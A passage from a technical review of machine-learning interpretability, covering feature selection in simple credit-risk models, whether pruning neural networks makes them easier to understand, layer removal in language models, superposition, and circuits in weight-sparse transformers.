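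The evidence on both sides depends on the choice of datasets. Rudin and colleagues support their claim that simple models match complex ones on tables with several earlier studies, including a 2023 benchmark of 196 datasets. Only 13 of those datasets meet the criteria of Erickson's group. Because the criteria exclude small tables and duplicates as well as flawed data, this weakens the benchmark as support but doesn't refute the claim. The group's own benchmark leaves out tables whose rows depend on time or whose population shifts, which is a serious omission for anyone working in a bank or a hospital.

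### Images and text

On images, simple models are clearly less accurate than neural networks. Even on handwritten digits, an easy case, an ordinary tree of depth 8 that Liu's group trained on the true labels was 19 points less accurate than the network. Wan's group tested a tree on CIFAR-100 that used features computed by a network, and it was still over eleven points behind.

A decision tree needs a table as input, so someone has to convert text into one first. One dataset that Babbar and colleagues used describes each of 4,600 emails with 57 measurements, such as how often certain words occur and how many capital letters there are. Those measurements may be enough to catch spam, but a tree given only word counts can't distinguish "the bank sued the customer" from "the customer sued the bank", because the counts are identical.

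### Removing input features

A model also becomes simpler if it uses fewer features. One way to remove them is an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the error. For one feature whose best weight without a penalty would be *b*, training then minimises

½(*w* − *b*)² + λ|*w*|.

The solution is *b* moved towards zero by λ, or exactly zero if *b* lies between −λ and λ. With λ = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.

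Stepwise removal starts with all the features, drops the one whose removal worsens the fit least, refits the model and repeats. For 42 features this takes about 900 fits, compared with 4.4 trillion for trying every subset. Like CART, the method is greedy, and in its basic form it never adds back a feature it has dropped.

Neither method reliably identifies which features matter when some of them are correlated. Suppose a patient's file contains nearly identical blood pressure readings from the left and right arms. If the best weight for either reading alone is 2, then weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 give almost the same predictions and exactly the same L1 penalty. Small random differences in the sample then determine which reading stays in the model.

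Equally good models of the FICO data can differ greatly in this respect. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse each model became. Scrambling the share of available credit that applicants were using raised logistic regression's loss by 23% but made no measurable difference to the two-layer additive model. The additive model relied more on the number of recent credit inquiries. So a feature's absence from a sparse model doesn't show that the feature is unrelated to default.

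Removing a feature also changes what the remaining weights mean. Suppose that

risk = 1 × debt − 2 × income,

and that income is higher by 0.8 on average for each extra unit of debt, because richer people borrow more. If an analyst drops income and refits the model, the weight on debt becomes 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. The new model predicts as well as any linear model can without income, but anyone who reads it will conclude that debt makes borrowers safer. For the same reason, deleting a column for race or sex doesn't remove its influence if other columns are correlated with it.

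### From an equation to a sentence

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured the cost of simplifying a model one step at a time. They started from a monomial, a product of all the features raised to fitted powers:

score = *a* × *x*₁^β₁ × *x*₂^β₂ × … × *x*ₘ^βₘ.

When *a* is positive, a positive exponent means that the risk rises with the feature, and a negative one means that it falls. For loan defaults the formula had 42 features. Training included an L1 penalty, but gradient descent didn't reliably bring exponents to exactly zero, so the formula needed separate pruning. From it, Lumadjeng's group derived four simpler models:

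- **Pruned monomial:** keeps only the largest exponents.
- **Directional rule:** also replaces each remaining exponent with +1 or −1.
- **Scorecard:** asks whether each remaining feature is above or below its median and awards one to five points.
- **Tally:** counts the conditions that hold.

They tested these on four financial datasets of 30,000 to 395,492 rows and averaged the results over five random splits. Defaults and frauds are rare, so they didn't use accuracy. Their main measure, PR-AUC, is roughly the share of flagged cases that are real, averaged over looser and stricter thresholds. Random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of positive cases, which is in brackets in the table. The second number in each cell is rank fidelity (Kendall's tau), which is 1 if a model ranks all cases in the same order as the full formula and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

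| Data | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (0.101) | 0.886 | 0.885 / 0.85 | 0.642 / 0.57 | 0.329 / 0.21 | 0.300 / 0.20 |
| Online shopping fraud (0.094) | 0.647 | 0.647 / 0.85 | 0.639 / 0.83 | 0.333 / 0.67 | 0.291 / 0.66 |
| Credit default (0.221) | 0.380 | 0.377 / 0.82 | 0.381 / 0.74 | 0.303 / 0.38 | 0.334 / 0.53 |
| Card fraud (0.002) | 0.677 | 0.675 / 0.70 | 0.621 / 0.61 | 0.018 / 0.26 | 0.017 / 0.41 |

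Pruning barely lowered the score, partly because the group chose to keep as many features as it took to stay within 0.01 of the full formula on validation data. The small number of features needed is more informative. The loan model that the group later showed to people kept only seven of 42. A method that removed features during training, so that the remaining exponents could adjust, kept nearly the same features and scored slightly higher.

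Rank fidelity fell faster than PR-AUC. In the card data, this is because 99.7% of all pairs consist of two legitimate transactions. A simpler model can reorder those freely, which greatly lowers fidelity, without missing any more fraud.

Lumadjeng and colleagues can also estimate the directional rule's fidelity before testing it. They calculate the correlation ρ between the logarithms of the two scores from the exponents and the way the features vary together, then convert it with

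predicted fidelity = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ).

For two unrelated, equally variable features with exponents 3 and 1, ρ is 0.89 and the predicted fidelity is 0.70. The predictions were off by 0.017 on average on three of the datasets, but by 0.236 on the shopping data, where many cases have tied scores.

The scorecards' poor results reflect the choice to cut every feature at its median more than a general weakness of scorecards. The pruned card-fraud model has three features. If they are unrelated, about one transaction in eight meets all three conditions, so even if that group contained every fraud, only about 1.4% of it would be fraudulent. That is close to the measured PR-AUC. Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed the cutoffs to isolate the effect of turning numbers into yes-or-no conditions, and a bank would choose better ones.

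Calibration hardly changed. After the group readjusted each model's probabilities on validation data, the average gap between predicted and observed rates was at most 0.016 for every version. But a model that gave every borrower a 10.1% risk of default would also score well on this measure, so good calibration doesn't make up for a poor ranking.

The simplified rules also have problems that the scores don't measure. The loan model uses the interest and payments already received, so it could be used to monitor existing loans but not to decide on applications. It also treats high income as a sign of default. The exponent for income came from a formula that included 41 other features, and the simplified rule omits 35 of them. In the shopping model, the exponent for the customer's sex is only 0.01, compared with 0.56 for the number of accounts that share an internet address. The tally gives both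 conditions equal weight and flags a purchase only if all four conditions hold, so it can never flag a purchase by a customer of one sex.

Thirty-six people assessed the loan and shopping models without seeing how well the models predicted, and the group analysed the answers of 34. On average, participants found all three rules easier to understand than the pruned formula. The 14 people with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule for practical use in 57% of their assessments and a scorecard or tally in 29%. The 20 AI researchers chose the directional rule in 18% and a scorecard or tally in 72%. These preferences are only suggestive because so few people took part.

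When the group asked how a given feature condition affected the prediction, between 92% and 100% of answers were correct, but this is a much easier task than working out a prediction. Under the directional rule, the reader predicts default when interest received is high, total payments are low, and so on through seven features. The rule has no thresholds for "high" or "low" and no method for cases where some features suggest default and others don't, so a loan officer couldn't apply it by hand without going back to the formula.

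## Does pruning a trained network make it easier to understand?

A team that needs the accuracy of its neural network may not want to replace the network with a decision tree or a formula, but it can remove parts of the network and hope that the rest is easier to follow. Pruning methods are well tested and take little compute, so if they also made networks easier to understand, that benefit would require almost no extra work.

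### How pruning works

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero. It can remove weights that matter, because a small weight may multiply a large input. Suppose a neuron adds 0.2 × *x*1 and 0.9 × *x*2, where *x*1 is typically about 10 and *x*2 about 0.1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2, which changes the sum by about 2, although removing the 0.9 would change it by about 0.09. Wanda, which Sun and colleagues published in 2024, therefore scores each weight by its size times the typical size of its input, and removes the lowest-scoring weights of each neuron. It needs some sample inputs but no further training.

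Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, describe these methods and a third, SparseGPT, by the quantity that each tries to keep small:

- **Magnitude:** the sum of *w*² over the removed weights.
- **Wanda:** the sum of *w*² × the average of *x*² over the removed weights.
- **SparseGPT:** the average squared change in the layer's output.

Wanda and SparseGPT differ when inputs are correlated. If two inputs are nearly identical and have weights of 0.5 and −0.5, removing both weights hardly changes the output, but Wanda scores each removal as a separate loss.

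Heavy pruning usually lowers accuracy at first, so engineers finetune the network, training it a little more while keeping the removed weights at zero. They can train it on the true labels or on the original network's outputs (distillation). *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) introduced a more thorough method, which resets the surviving weights to their values from before training and trains the smaller network again. Networks pruned this way reached accuracy comparable to that of the originals.

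Removing whole neurons leaves fewer neurons to interpret than removing the same share of individual weights. The image network studied in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) has twelve similar blocks, each with a hidden layer of 3,072 neurons with 768 incoming weights each. If Wanda removes 70% of those weights, all 3,072 neurons remain, with about 230 incoming weights each. Removing 70% of the neurons instead would leave about 922, with 768 weights each. The number of weights is almost the same, but the first network has more than three times as many neurons to interpret. A weighted sum of 230 unnamed numbers is also not much easier to interpret than a sum of 768.

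Most research on pruning and interpretability has removed individual weights, so any gain in understanding would have to come from neurons that are easier to interpret, or from fewer neurons taking part in each decision.

### An early test on single units

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, considered three possibilities. Pruning might make a network easier to understand by removing spare weights that hide a simpler function. It might make the network harder to understand by forcing it to represent its concepts in a more compressed form. Or it might make no difference until accuracy fell.

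They tested this on ResNet-50, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. In each round they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained. They judged the network's units (filters that scan the image for a pattern) using network dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit responds most strongly with the parts that people have labelled as, say, sky or dog. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap between the two exceeds 5% of the area they cover together. This is a low bar, since two areas of 100 pixels each need to share only ten.

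Frankle and Bau examined 2,048 units, and the number that passed stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Below that level, the number fell along with accuracy. They concluded that pruning does no harm up to that point, but that "pruning does not cause interpretability to improve either".

Although the total stayed steady, some individual units changed. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the units that were interpretable at the start still were, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Only about 56% of the original unit labels still applied, so an analyst with a catalogue of the original network's units would have to redo much of it.

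Later work on single units largely agrees with these findings. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, von Rad and Seuffert (2024) pruned another image network, GoogLeNet, and found no significant relationship between the amount of pruning and an automatic interpretability score. Some networks with extremely low accuracy still scored high, so the score may be a poor guide. *Concept-Monitor* (2023) reports that after pruning and resetting, some neurons responded to simple concepts such as colours before any retraining. The choice of which weights to remove therefore carries some information, but finding a colour detector in an untrained network does little to explain how the finished network will make decisions.

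### Five levels of measurement

Even if pruning leaves a network's units equally readable, it could simplify the network's decisions by making each one use fewer units. Zhang tested this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches. Zhang pruned it to several levels and finetuned each version for two passes through the ImageNet training images.

Finetuning changes a network even without pruning, so Zhang also finetuned the unpruned network in the same way as a control. The original network was 83.7% accurate, the finetuned control 81.6%, and the version with 70% of its weights removed 80.4%. The finetuning recipe therefore accounts for 2.1 of the 3.3 points lost between the original and the pruned network. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

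The comparison covers five levels:

- **Weights.** A program splits the neurons of each block into groups with strong connections inside and weak ones between. The modularity gap measures how much cleaner the split is than in copies with the weights shuffled.
- **Neurons.** Discriminability measures how well a neuron's activity separates one class of images from the rest, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfectly).
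- **Features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses the first one's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Zhang scored these features in the same way as the neurons.
- **Class circuits.** These are small sets of internal parts that suffice to reproduce the network's decisions about one class.
- **Attribution maps.** These rank the pixels of an image by their importance for the prediction. Zhang measured how much faster the network loses confidence when pixels disappear in the map's order than when they disappear in random order.

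The table gives the results for Wanda pruning with finetuning on labels. Higher is better in every row except circuit size.

| Measure | Original | Finetuned only | 70% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neuron discriminability | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Feature discriminability | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | not compared |
| Circuit size, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 0.24 points above original | 15.8% | 15.8% |
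| Map's advantage over random order | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Only the weights became simpler, and even their added structure is mostly in the pattern of missing weights. When the shuffled copies keep the same zeros, the gap at 70% sparsity is 0.33 instead of 0.54.

At 70% sparsity, neurons score lower on separating classes than in the original network. The control, finetuning without pruning, lowered the score even further, so pruning seems to have offset part of the loss. Without the control, the drop could be mistaken for an effect of pruning. In a second transformer, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score, so it would be unwise to claim that pruning either raises or lowers it.

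### Circuits compared at equal fidelity

Zhang divides the network into 74,160 nodes, most of them single neurons or single dimensions of a layer's output. To find the circuit for a class such as American alligator, the method works like this:

1. Run the full network and record whether it predicts "alligator" for each image.
2. Give every node a switch. A node that is off outputs its average over many images, so it carries no information about the current one.
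3. Train the switches to keep two things low: the errors in reproducing the network's decisions, and λ times the approximate number of nodes left on.
4. Trim each network's circuit to the smallest size that reaches a common level of fidelity.

The last step is needed because a circuit can be small simply because it is a poor copy. Zhang measured fidelity with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

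If a network predicts "alligator" for 5 of 100 images, a circuit that never predicts "alligator" agrees with the network 95% of the time, but its κ is 0. For each class, the target κ for all the compared networks' circuits was the lowest that any of them had reached, and these targets averaged 0.69. For alligators, trimming reduced the original network's circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

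Switching off many nodes also amplifies the rest, because transformers divide their activity by its spread at many points, and the spread shrinks when many nodes are off. A few nodes can then have the effect of many. Zhang prevented this by keeping the divisor at or above its value in the full network.

Across 100 classes, the original network's circuits contained 15.0% of its nodes on average, or about 11,100. The circuits in the four Wanda-pruned networks were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or roughly 420 to 620 extra nodes. In a separate comparison with the finetuned control, finetuning added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning made the circuits even larger, at 2.12 points above the original's. Pruning didn't make the circuits of different classes more separate either.

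The same circuits have about a third as many weights as the originals at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because the whole network has fewer weights. Their share of the surviving weights is slightly larger (24.2% and 24.9%, against 22.8% for the original circuits). Zhang prefers to count nodes because those are what a reader has to interpret. Pruning does leave fewer connections to trace between nodes, but even at 90% sparsity a circuit has roughly two million, far too many to trace by hand.

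Pruned circuits appear to be no smaller than the original network's, but it is less certain that they are larger. When Zhang switched off a random tenth of the nodes, the original network kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-sparse networks kept about half, and the 90%-sparse networks kept almost none. Pruned circuits may therefore need more nodes partly because the method switches the other nodes off. When Zhang replaced a node's output with its value on another image instead of its average, the circuits at 70% sparsity were still larger than the original's, but at 90% there was no clear difference.

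The results also depend on other details of the method. Showing the training images sorted by class instead of shuffled raised one difference at 90% sparsity from 1.46 points to 6.1. Without the limit on rescaling, the pruned networks' circuits looked slightly smaller than the original's, but the difference was not statistically clear. None of the alternatives Zhang tried gave a clear reduction. The absolute sizes are less reliable than the differences, since a stronger penalty on nodes halved the size of the original network's circuits to 7.5% on a sample of 20 classes.

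### Putting the missing weights back

Comparing circuit sizes is useful only if the circuits contain what the network relies on. Zhang could check this because pruning harms some classes much more than others. If the alligator circuit contains what the network needs to recognise alligators, restoring the weights that pruning removed from that circuit should repair most of the damage to that class.

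For this test, Zhang pruned the original network to 70% sparsity without finetuning, so that all the damage came from the missing weights. Accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48%. Zhang then restored a sample of the removed weights that connect nodes in the original alligator circuit, and accuracy returned to 92%. Over all 100 classes, restoring such weights undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% from magnitude pruning. Damage here is the drop in the log probability that the network gave the right class.

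Each repair restored about three million weights on average. Restoring that many might help wherever they were, so Zhang also restored the same number in other classes' circuits or among random nodes, which undid at most 42% of the damage. The circuit might also contain more of the weights that matter to every class, so Zhang ran a stricter comparison with weights outside the circuit, matched by layer and pruning score. Restoring the circuit's weights undid 94% of Wanda's damage, while restoring exactly as many matched weights undid 8%.

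This is good evidence that the original network's circuits capture what each class depends on, but Zhang did not run the test on the pruned networks' circuits. Two extractions with the same image order shared only about four fifths of their nodes, so the exact list of nodes isn't unique. Nobody could yet read a list of 11,000 nodes as an explanation.

Neither pruning method rewards a network for handling each class separately, which may be why the decisions did not become simpler. Zhang suggests that pruning only deletes weights after dense training has organised the network's computation, whereas training a network to be sparse from the start could organise the computation differently.

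### Better saliency maps after light pruning?

Two studies from 2025 had results more favourable to pruning. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) pruned ResNet-18, a smaller network from the same family as ResNet-50, on ten ImageNet classes. After each round of pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained the network. Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% with up to 70% of the weights removed.

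They then made saliency maps, also called attribution maps, with two methods. Plain gradients measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly, and integrated gradients add up such changes along a path from a neutral image to the real one. The maps of pruned networks concentrated on fewer pixels. To test whether these pixels mattered, Suwal's group removed the highest-ranked pixels first and measured how fast accuracy fell. By this test, plain-gradient maps were best at 20% pruning, while integrated-gradient maps improved only beyond 30% and were best at 50% to 70%.

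The group also used a program that extracts recurring visual patterns, or concepts, from a network's activity. For the parachute class, the original network's main patterns were bright canopies against the sky. From 30% pruning onwards, water, fabric folds and unrelated textures also appeared, and at 70% most patterns below the top one were mixed or irrelevant. Yet integrated gradients scored among their best at 70%, where the concepts looked worst. The concept result is suggestive at most, because it rests on visual judgment of a single class.

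In *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues tested four networks and measured how much of each saliency map fell within the outline of the object. They found "sweet spots" where both accuracy and the map scores improved, at 15% sparsity for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50. One transformer had a partial sweet spot at 50% and the other had none.

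A sensible-looking map that highlights the object may not show what the network actually used. If a network recognises fish by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water. In the two ResNets, the map scores held steady or rose as accuracy fell, which also suggests that the scores measure something other than how well the map explains the prediction.

Cassano and colleagues also tested what they call human alignment, which is accuracy on distorted images that people recognise almost perfectly, such as silhouettes. It mostly fell with pruning. ResNet-18 did improve on silhouettes at the 1st, 8th, 10th, 12th and 14th pruning steps, but these steps are scattered and the gains could easily be chance. A network that recognises silhouettes as people do may also still be hard to understand.

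Neither study compares its pruned networks with an unpruned one that had the same retraining. This matters more for Cassano's group, whose method keeps the trained weights and repeats the whole training schedule after each cut. Sparser networks therefore get more training, which might account for some of the sweet spots. Zhang's results show how leaving out this comparison can mislead. One score measures how quickly the network becomes confident as pixels are added to a blank image in the map's order. It was 0.599 for the original transformer, 0.662 at 70% sparsity, and 0.708 for the control, which was retrained but not pruned. Higher scores are better, so pruning appears to help when compared with the original, but retraining without pruning raised the score more.

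Suwal's networks are less exposed to this problem because each round restarts from the initial weights. The group would still need to train several unpruned networks separately to show that a gain at 10% or 20% pruning exceeds the normal variation between training runs.

Fragility could also explain some of Suwal's results. In Zhang's experiments, removing pixels in the map's order lowered confidence faster in the pruned networks, which is normally a sign of better maps. But so did removing pixels in random order, and at 90% sparsity the maps were barely better than random. Suwal and colleagues don't report results for a random order. At 50% sparsity, Zhang's networks were no more sensitive to random removal than the control, so fragility plausibly explains the gains at 70% but poorly explains those at 10% or 20%. Light pruning may therefore sharpen some saliency maps, and retraining the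 unpruned networks on the same schedule would be a fairly easy way to test this.

### Pruning and the features of language models

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to study language models, but training one takes a lot of compute. Gupte and colleagues tested whether autoencoders trained on the original model still work after pruning. They pruned four language models to up to 50% sparsity and retrained nothing. Magnitude pruning worsened the autoencoders' performance most and SparseGPT least, as the quantities these methods minimise would suggest, and the middle layers were the most sensitive. Pruning can therefore make an existing analysis of a model out of date.

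Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) give a more hopeful account in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*. They trained new autoencoders on pruned models and matched their features with those of the original. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, 76.0% of the rarest features survived, compared with only 14.6% of the most frequent. They suggest that pruning acts as a kind of feature selection that removes generic features and keeps specialised ones.

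There are reasons to doubt this. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points had at most 3.9% of their features in common by the same criterion, so it is hard to say which features are the model's. Borobia and colleagues used one random seed as the reference for comparing the original and pruned models. If the autoencoders for those two models started from the same random numbers, some features may match for that reason alone, especially rare ones, which training adjusts least. A feature's survival also didn't predict its importance, since switching off the best-matched features affected the model's output about as much as switching off the worst-matched.

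They also report that an autoencoder trained on the original Gemma 3 could still reconstruct 97.6% of the variation in the model's activity after pruning with Wanda had removed half of its weights. But pruning had also raised the model's perplexity from 64 to 34,020. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so the model had become useless at predicting text. A good reconstruction shows that the activity still has a form similar to the original model's, but it doesn't show that the pruned model works or that anyone understands it.

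### Removing whole layers

Removing a layer removes all its neurons, which leaves the reader fewer parts to study. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested which abilities language models keep after layers are removed. They removed either the layers whose output was most similar to their input or the last layers. They then finetuned the shortened model on answers generated by the original model, a form of distillation.

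With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but 63.4% on tasks where it had to write a solution or a summary. The loss was severe in school mathematics, even after the researchers finetuned all the weights on that kind of problem. Llama's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 0.9% after the cut and recovered to 51.5% with finetuning. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%, while Mistral-7B, which started at 46.1%, recovered to only 11.3%.

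Part of the problem is that shortened models make mistakes in basic arithmetic. One correctly worked out that 32 chickens laying 6 eggs each would produce 32 × 6 eggs a day, but gave the answer as 364. To test arithmetic without requiring a long solution, Shrestha's group asked for only the first digit of the answer to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy to 29%, and finetuning recovered only part of the loss. The shortened models also wrote code with unmatched brackets.

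More training might repair more of the damage. Shrestha and colleagues also tested a public model that had lost half its layers and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens (words or parts of words). It still did badly at arithmetic. However, the model's developers reported better results after further stages of training, and Shrestha and colleagues don't claim that recovery is impossible.

The layer-pruning experiments measured what the shortened models could do but did not test whether people understood them better. There seems to be no evidence that removing layers makes a model easier to understand. A model with three quarters of its layers still has far too many neurons for a person to follow, and finetuning may change what those neurons do.

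Layer removal has been more informative as an experiment on the original model. Shrestha's group removed one layer at a time, putting each back before removing the next. Removing some layers made almost no difference. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama made it much worse at arithmetic, though its text remained fluent and its summarising mostly stable. An engineer who wants to know how Llama adds numbers now has a good idea of which layers to study first in the complete model.

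## Training networks to be sparse from the start

Zhang pruned an image classifier that had been trained with all its weights available, and the circuits behind its decisions got no smaller. A network trained from the start with only a few connections per neuron may organise its computation differently. The main reason to expect this is a theory of why ordinary networks are hard to understand, which also explains why shrinking a network can make it harder to understand.

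### Concepts that share neurons

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts, while a monosemantic neuron responds to only one. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts share neurons.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in very small networks. Each network takes a list of concept strengths *x*, squeezes it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to rebuild the original:

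*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*),

where *W* holds the weights, *b* is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In one experiment, the network had to store five concepts in two numbers. When the concepts were always present, it stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each concept was usually absent, it stored more than two by letting them overlap.

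In the simplest form of overlap, the network stores two concepts in one number with opposite signs, *h* = *x*1 − *x*2. It then recovers *x*1 as ReLU(*h*) and *x*2 as ReLU(−*h*).

| Concepts present | Stored number | Rebuilt *x*1 | Rebuilt *x*2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*1 = 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| *x*2 = 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| *x*1 = 0.8 and *x*2 = 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Sharing causes no error unless both concepts appear together. Suppose each appears independently in 10% of inputs, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average squared error is then 0.003. Storing only *x*1 and always using the average for *x*2 would give an error of 0.031, about nine times as large. If both concepts were always present, sharing would give four times the error of storing only one. Most concepts that matter in text are rare, so sharing should lower the error of a network trained on text.

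Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy approximation of a much larger one in which each concept has its own neuron. They say it is very unclear how much of what they saw in toy models applies to real networks. If the suggestion is right, a smaller network has fewer neurons to study, but each one mixes more concepts.

### Does a bigger network have clearer neurons?

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, studied a small language model trained on children's stories. One of its layers had 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight could be active for any token. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to copy it. A typical neuron in the copy drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One neuron combined four unrelated kinds of prediction: body parts after "own", verbs after "they", the words "again" or "in" after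 "together", and expressions of time after "upon".

They also compared whole models of different widths. For each of 100 neurons per model, GPT-4o-mini (an OpenAI language model) wrote a description of the texts that activated the neuron most. It then used the description to guess whether each of 20 new texts activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Correct guesses |
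|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 256 | 56.5% |
| Ordinary | 1,024 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary | 8,192 | 66.7% |
| At most eight neurons active per layer | 8,192 | 86.6% |

The scores are uncertain by about five points, so the evidence that width alone helps is fairly weak. Limiting how many neurons can be active helped much more.

Other studies disagree about whether larger networks are easier to interpret. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that toy networks became more monosemantic with more neurons per layer, though they required more computation. But *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), a large study with human participants, found that neither larger size nor other design choices made single units of image networks easier to interpret. Larger networks may use their extra neurons to learn more concepts instead of separating the ones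 they already have, in which case size alone would be a poor predictor of interpretability.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections between neurons instead. They trained language models on 35 billion tokens of Python code written by larger models. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then steadily reduced the share they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

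Magnitude pruning also keeps the largest weights, but it removes the rest after the network has been trained. In Gao's method, the set of surviving weights can change at every step, because a weight at zero returns if its next update is large enough. The network therefore has half of its training to learn to work with few connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each neuron typically ends up with a few dozen connections, compared with thousands in an ordinary (dense) network.

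To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao's group wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it continues with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with a loss of 0.15. They used the method that Zhang later adapted for image networks, with trained on-off switches and switched-off nodes held at their average. A node here is a neuron or one of the numbers that a layer reads, writes or passes through attention. (The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a typical *p* of 86%.)

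When the sparse and dense models predicted Python code equally well, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit badly damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the model depended on those nodes.

An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, which makes the figure of 16 hard to interpret. If ten nodes each feed the same ten others, a dense model has 100 edges between them and a sparse one might have ten, but a reader has to understand 20 nodes in both. Zhang counted nodes for this reason. Drori (2026) also counted nodes in an independent replication using simple English stories, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. On two of three tasks, sparse models needed fewer nodes than a dense model with the same loss. On the third, telling questions from statements, only some of the sparse models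 needed fewer, and the difference was smaller.

### How one model closes a string

The circuit for choosing the closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, which gives each token a key and a value, and gives the current token a query. The head multiplies the query by every key, converts the products into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. The circuit works like this:

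1. In an early layer, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as the key and the second's as the value. The current token's query is always positive, so the head draws mostly on the opening mark.
3. If the head's output is positive, the model closes the string with a double mark. If it is negative, it uses a single one.

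For example, suppose the product of query and key is 6 for the opening mark and 0 for 20 other tokens. The opening mark's share is *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + 20), or 95%, so the output consists almost entirely of the type of the mark.

The two neurons, the key and query, and the value together have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 may serve other purposes. Gao's group checked the nodes on all kinds of Python code, and only some kept exactly the same meaning.

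### A circuit that predicted a failure

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket, as in "[4, 7", or two, as in "[[4, 7". An attention head attends equally to all tokens and averages a signal present only on opening brackets. A second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The average depends on both the number of brackets and the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15. In a text of ten tokens, a simple list has an average of 0.1 and a nested list 0.2, so the model gets both right. In a text of 40 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.05, and the model closes it with one bracket instead of two.

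Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the full model with nothing switched off. Dense models of similar ability failed the same way, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they also average over the text. The group also put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list, which made the sparse model close the list with two brackets.

This is much better evidence than a small circuit alone, because the explanation could have been wrong about inputs that nobody had used to find it. But the explanation is incomplete. The group left out 59 other nodes, removed some parts by hand as redundant, and rescaled two others to compensate. They chose the three circuits they studied closely because these looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly interpretable.

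### Small circuits that mislead

Drori's replication also gives reasons to distrust circuits found this way. In one task, the model completes sentences such as "when Rita was tired" with "she" or "he". Drori changed the target so that the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A model would have no reason to learn this rule, but the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task had about ten nodes. Switching off the right combination of nodes can therefore produce behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

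Even a circuit for a real task can work differently from the full model. In the circuit for "he" and "she", one attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the full model it concentrated on the name. Some nodes also changed their meaning when the others were off. One node detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

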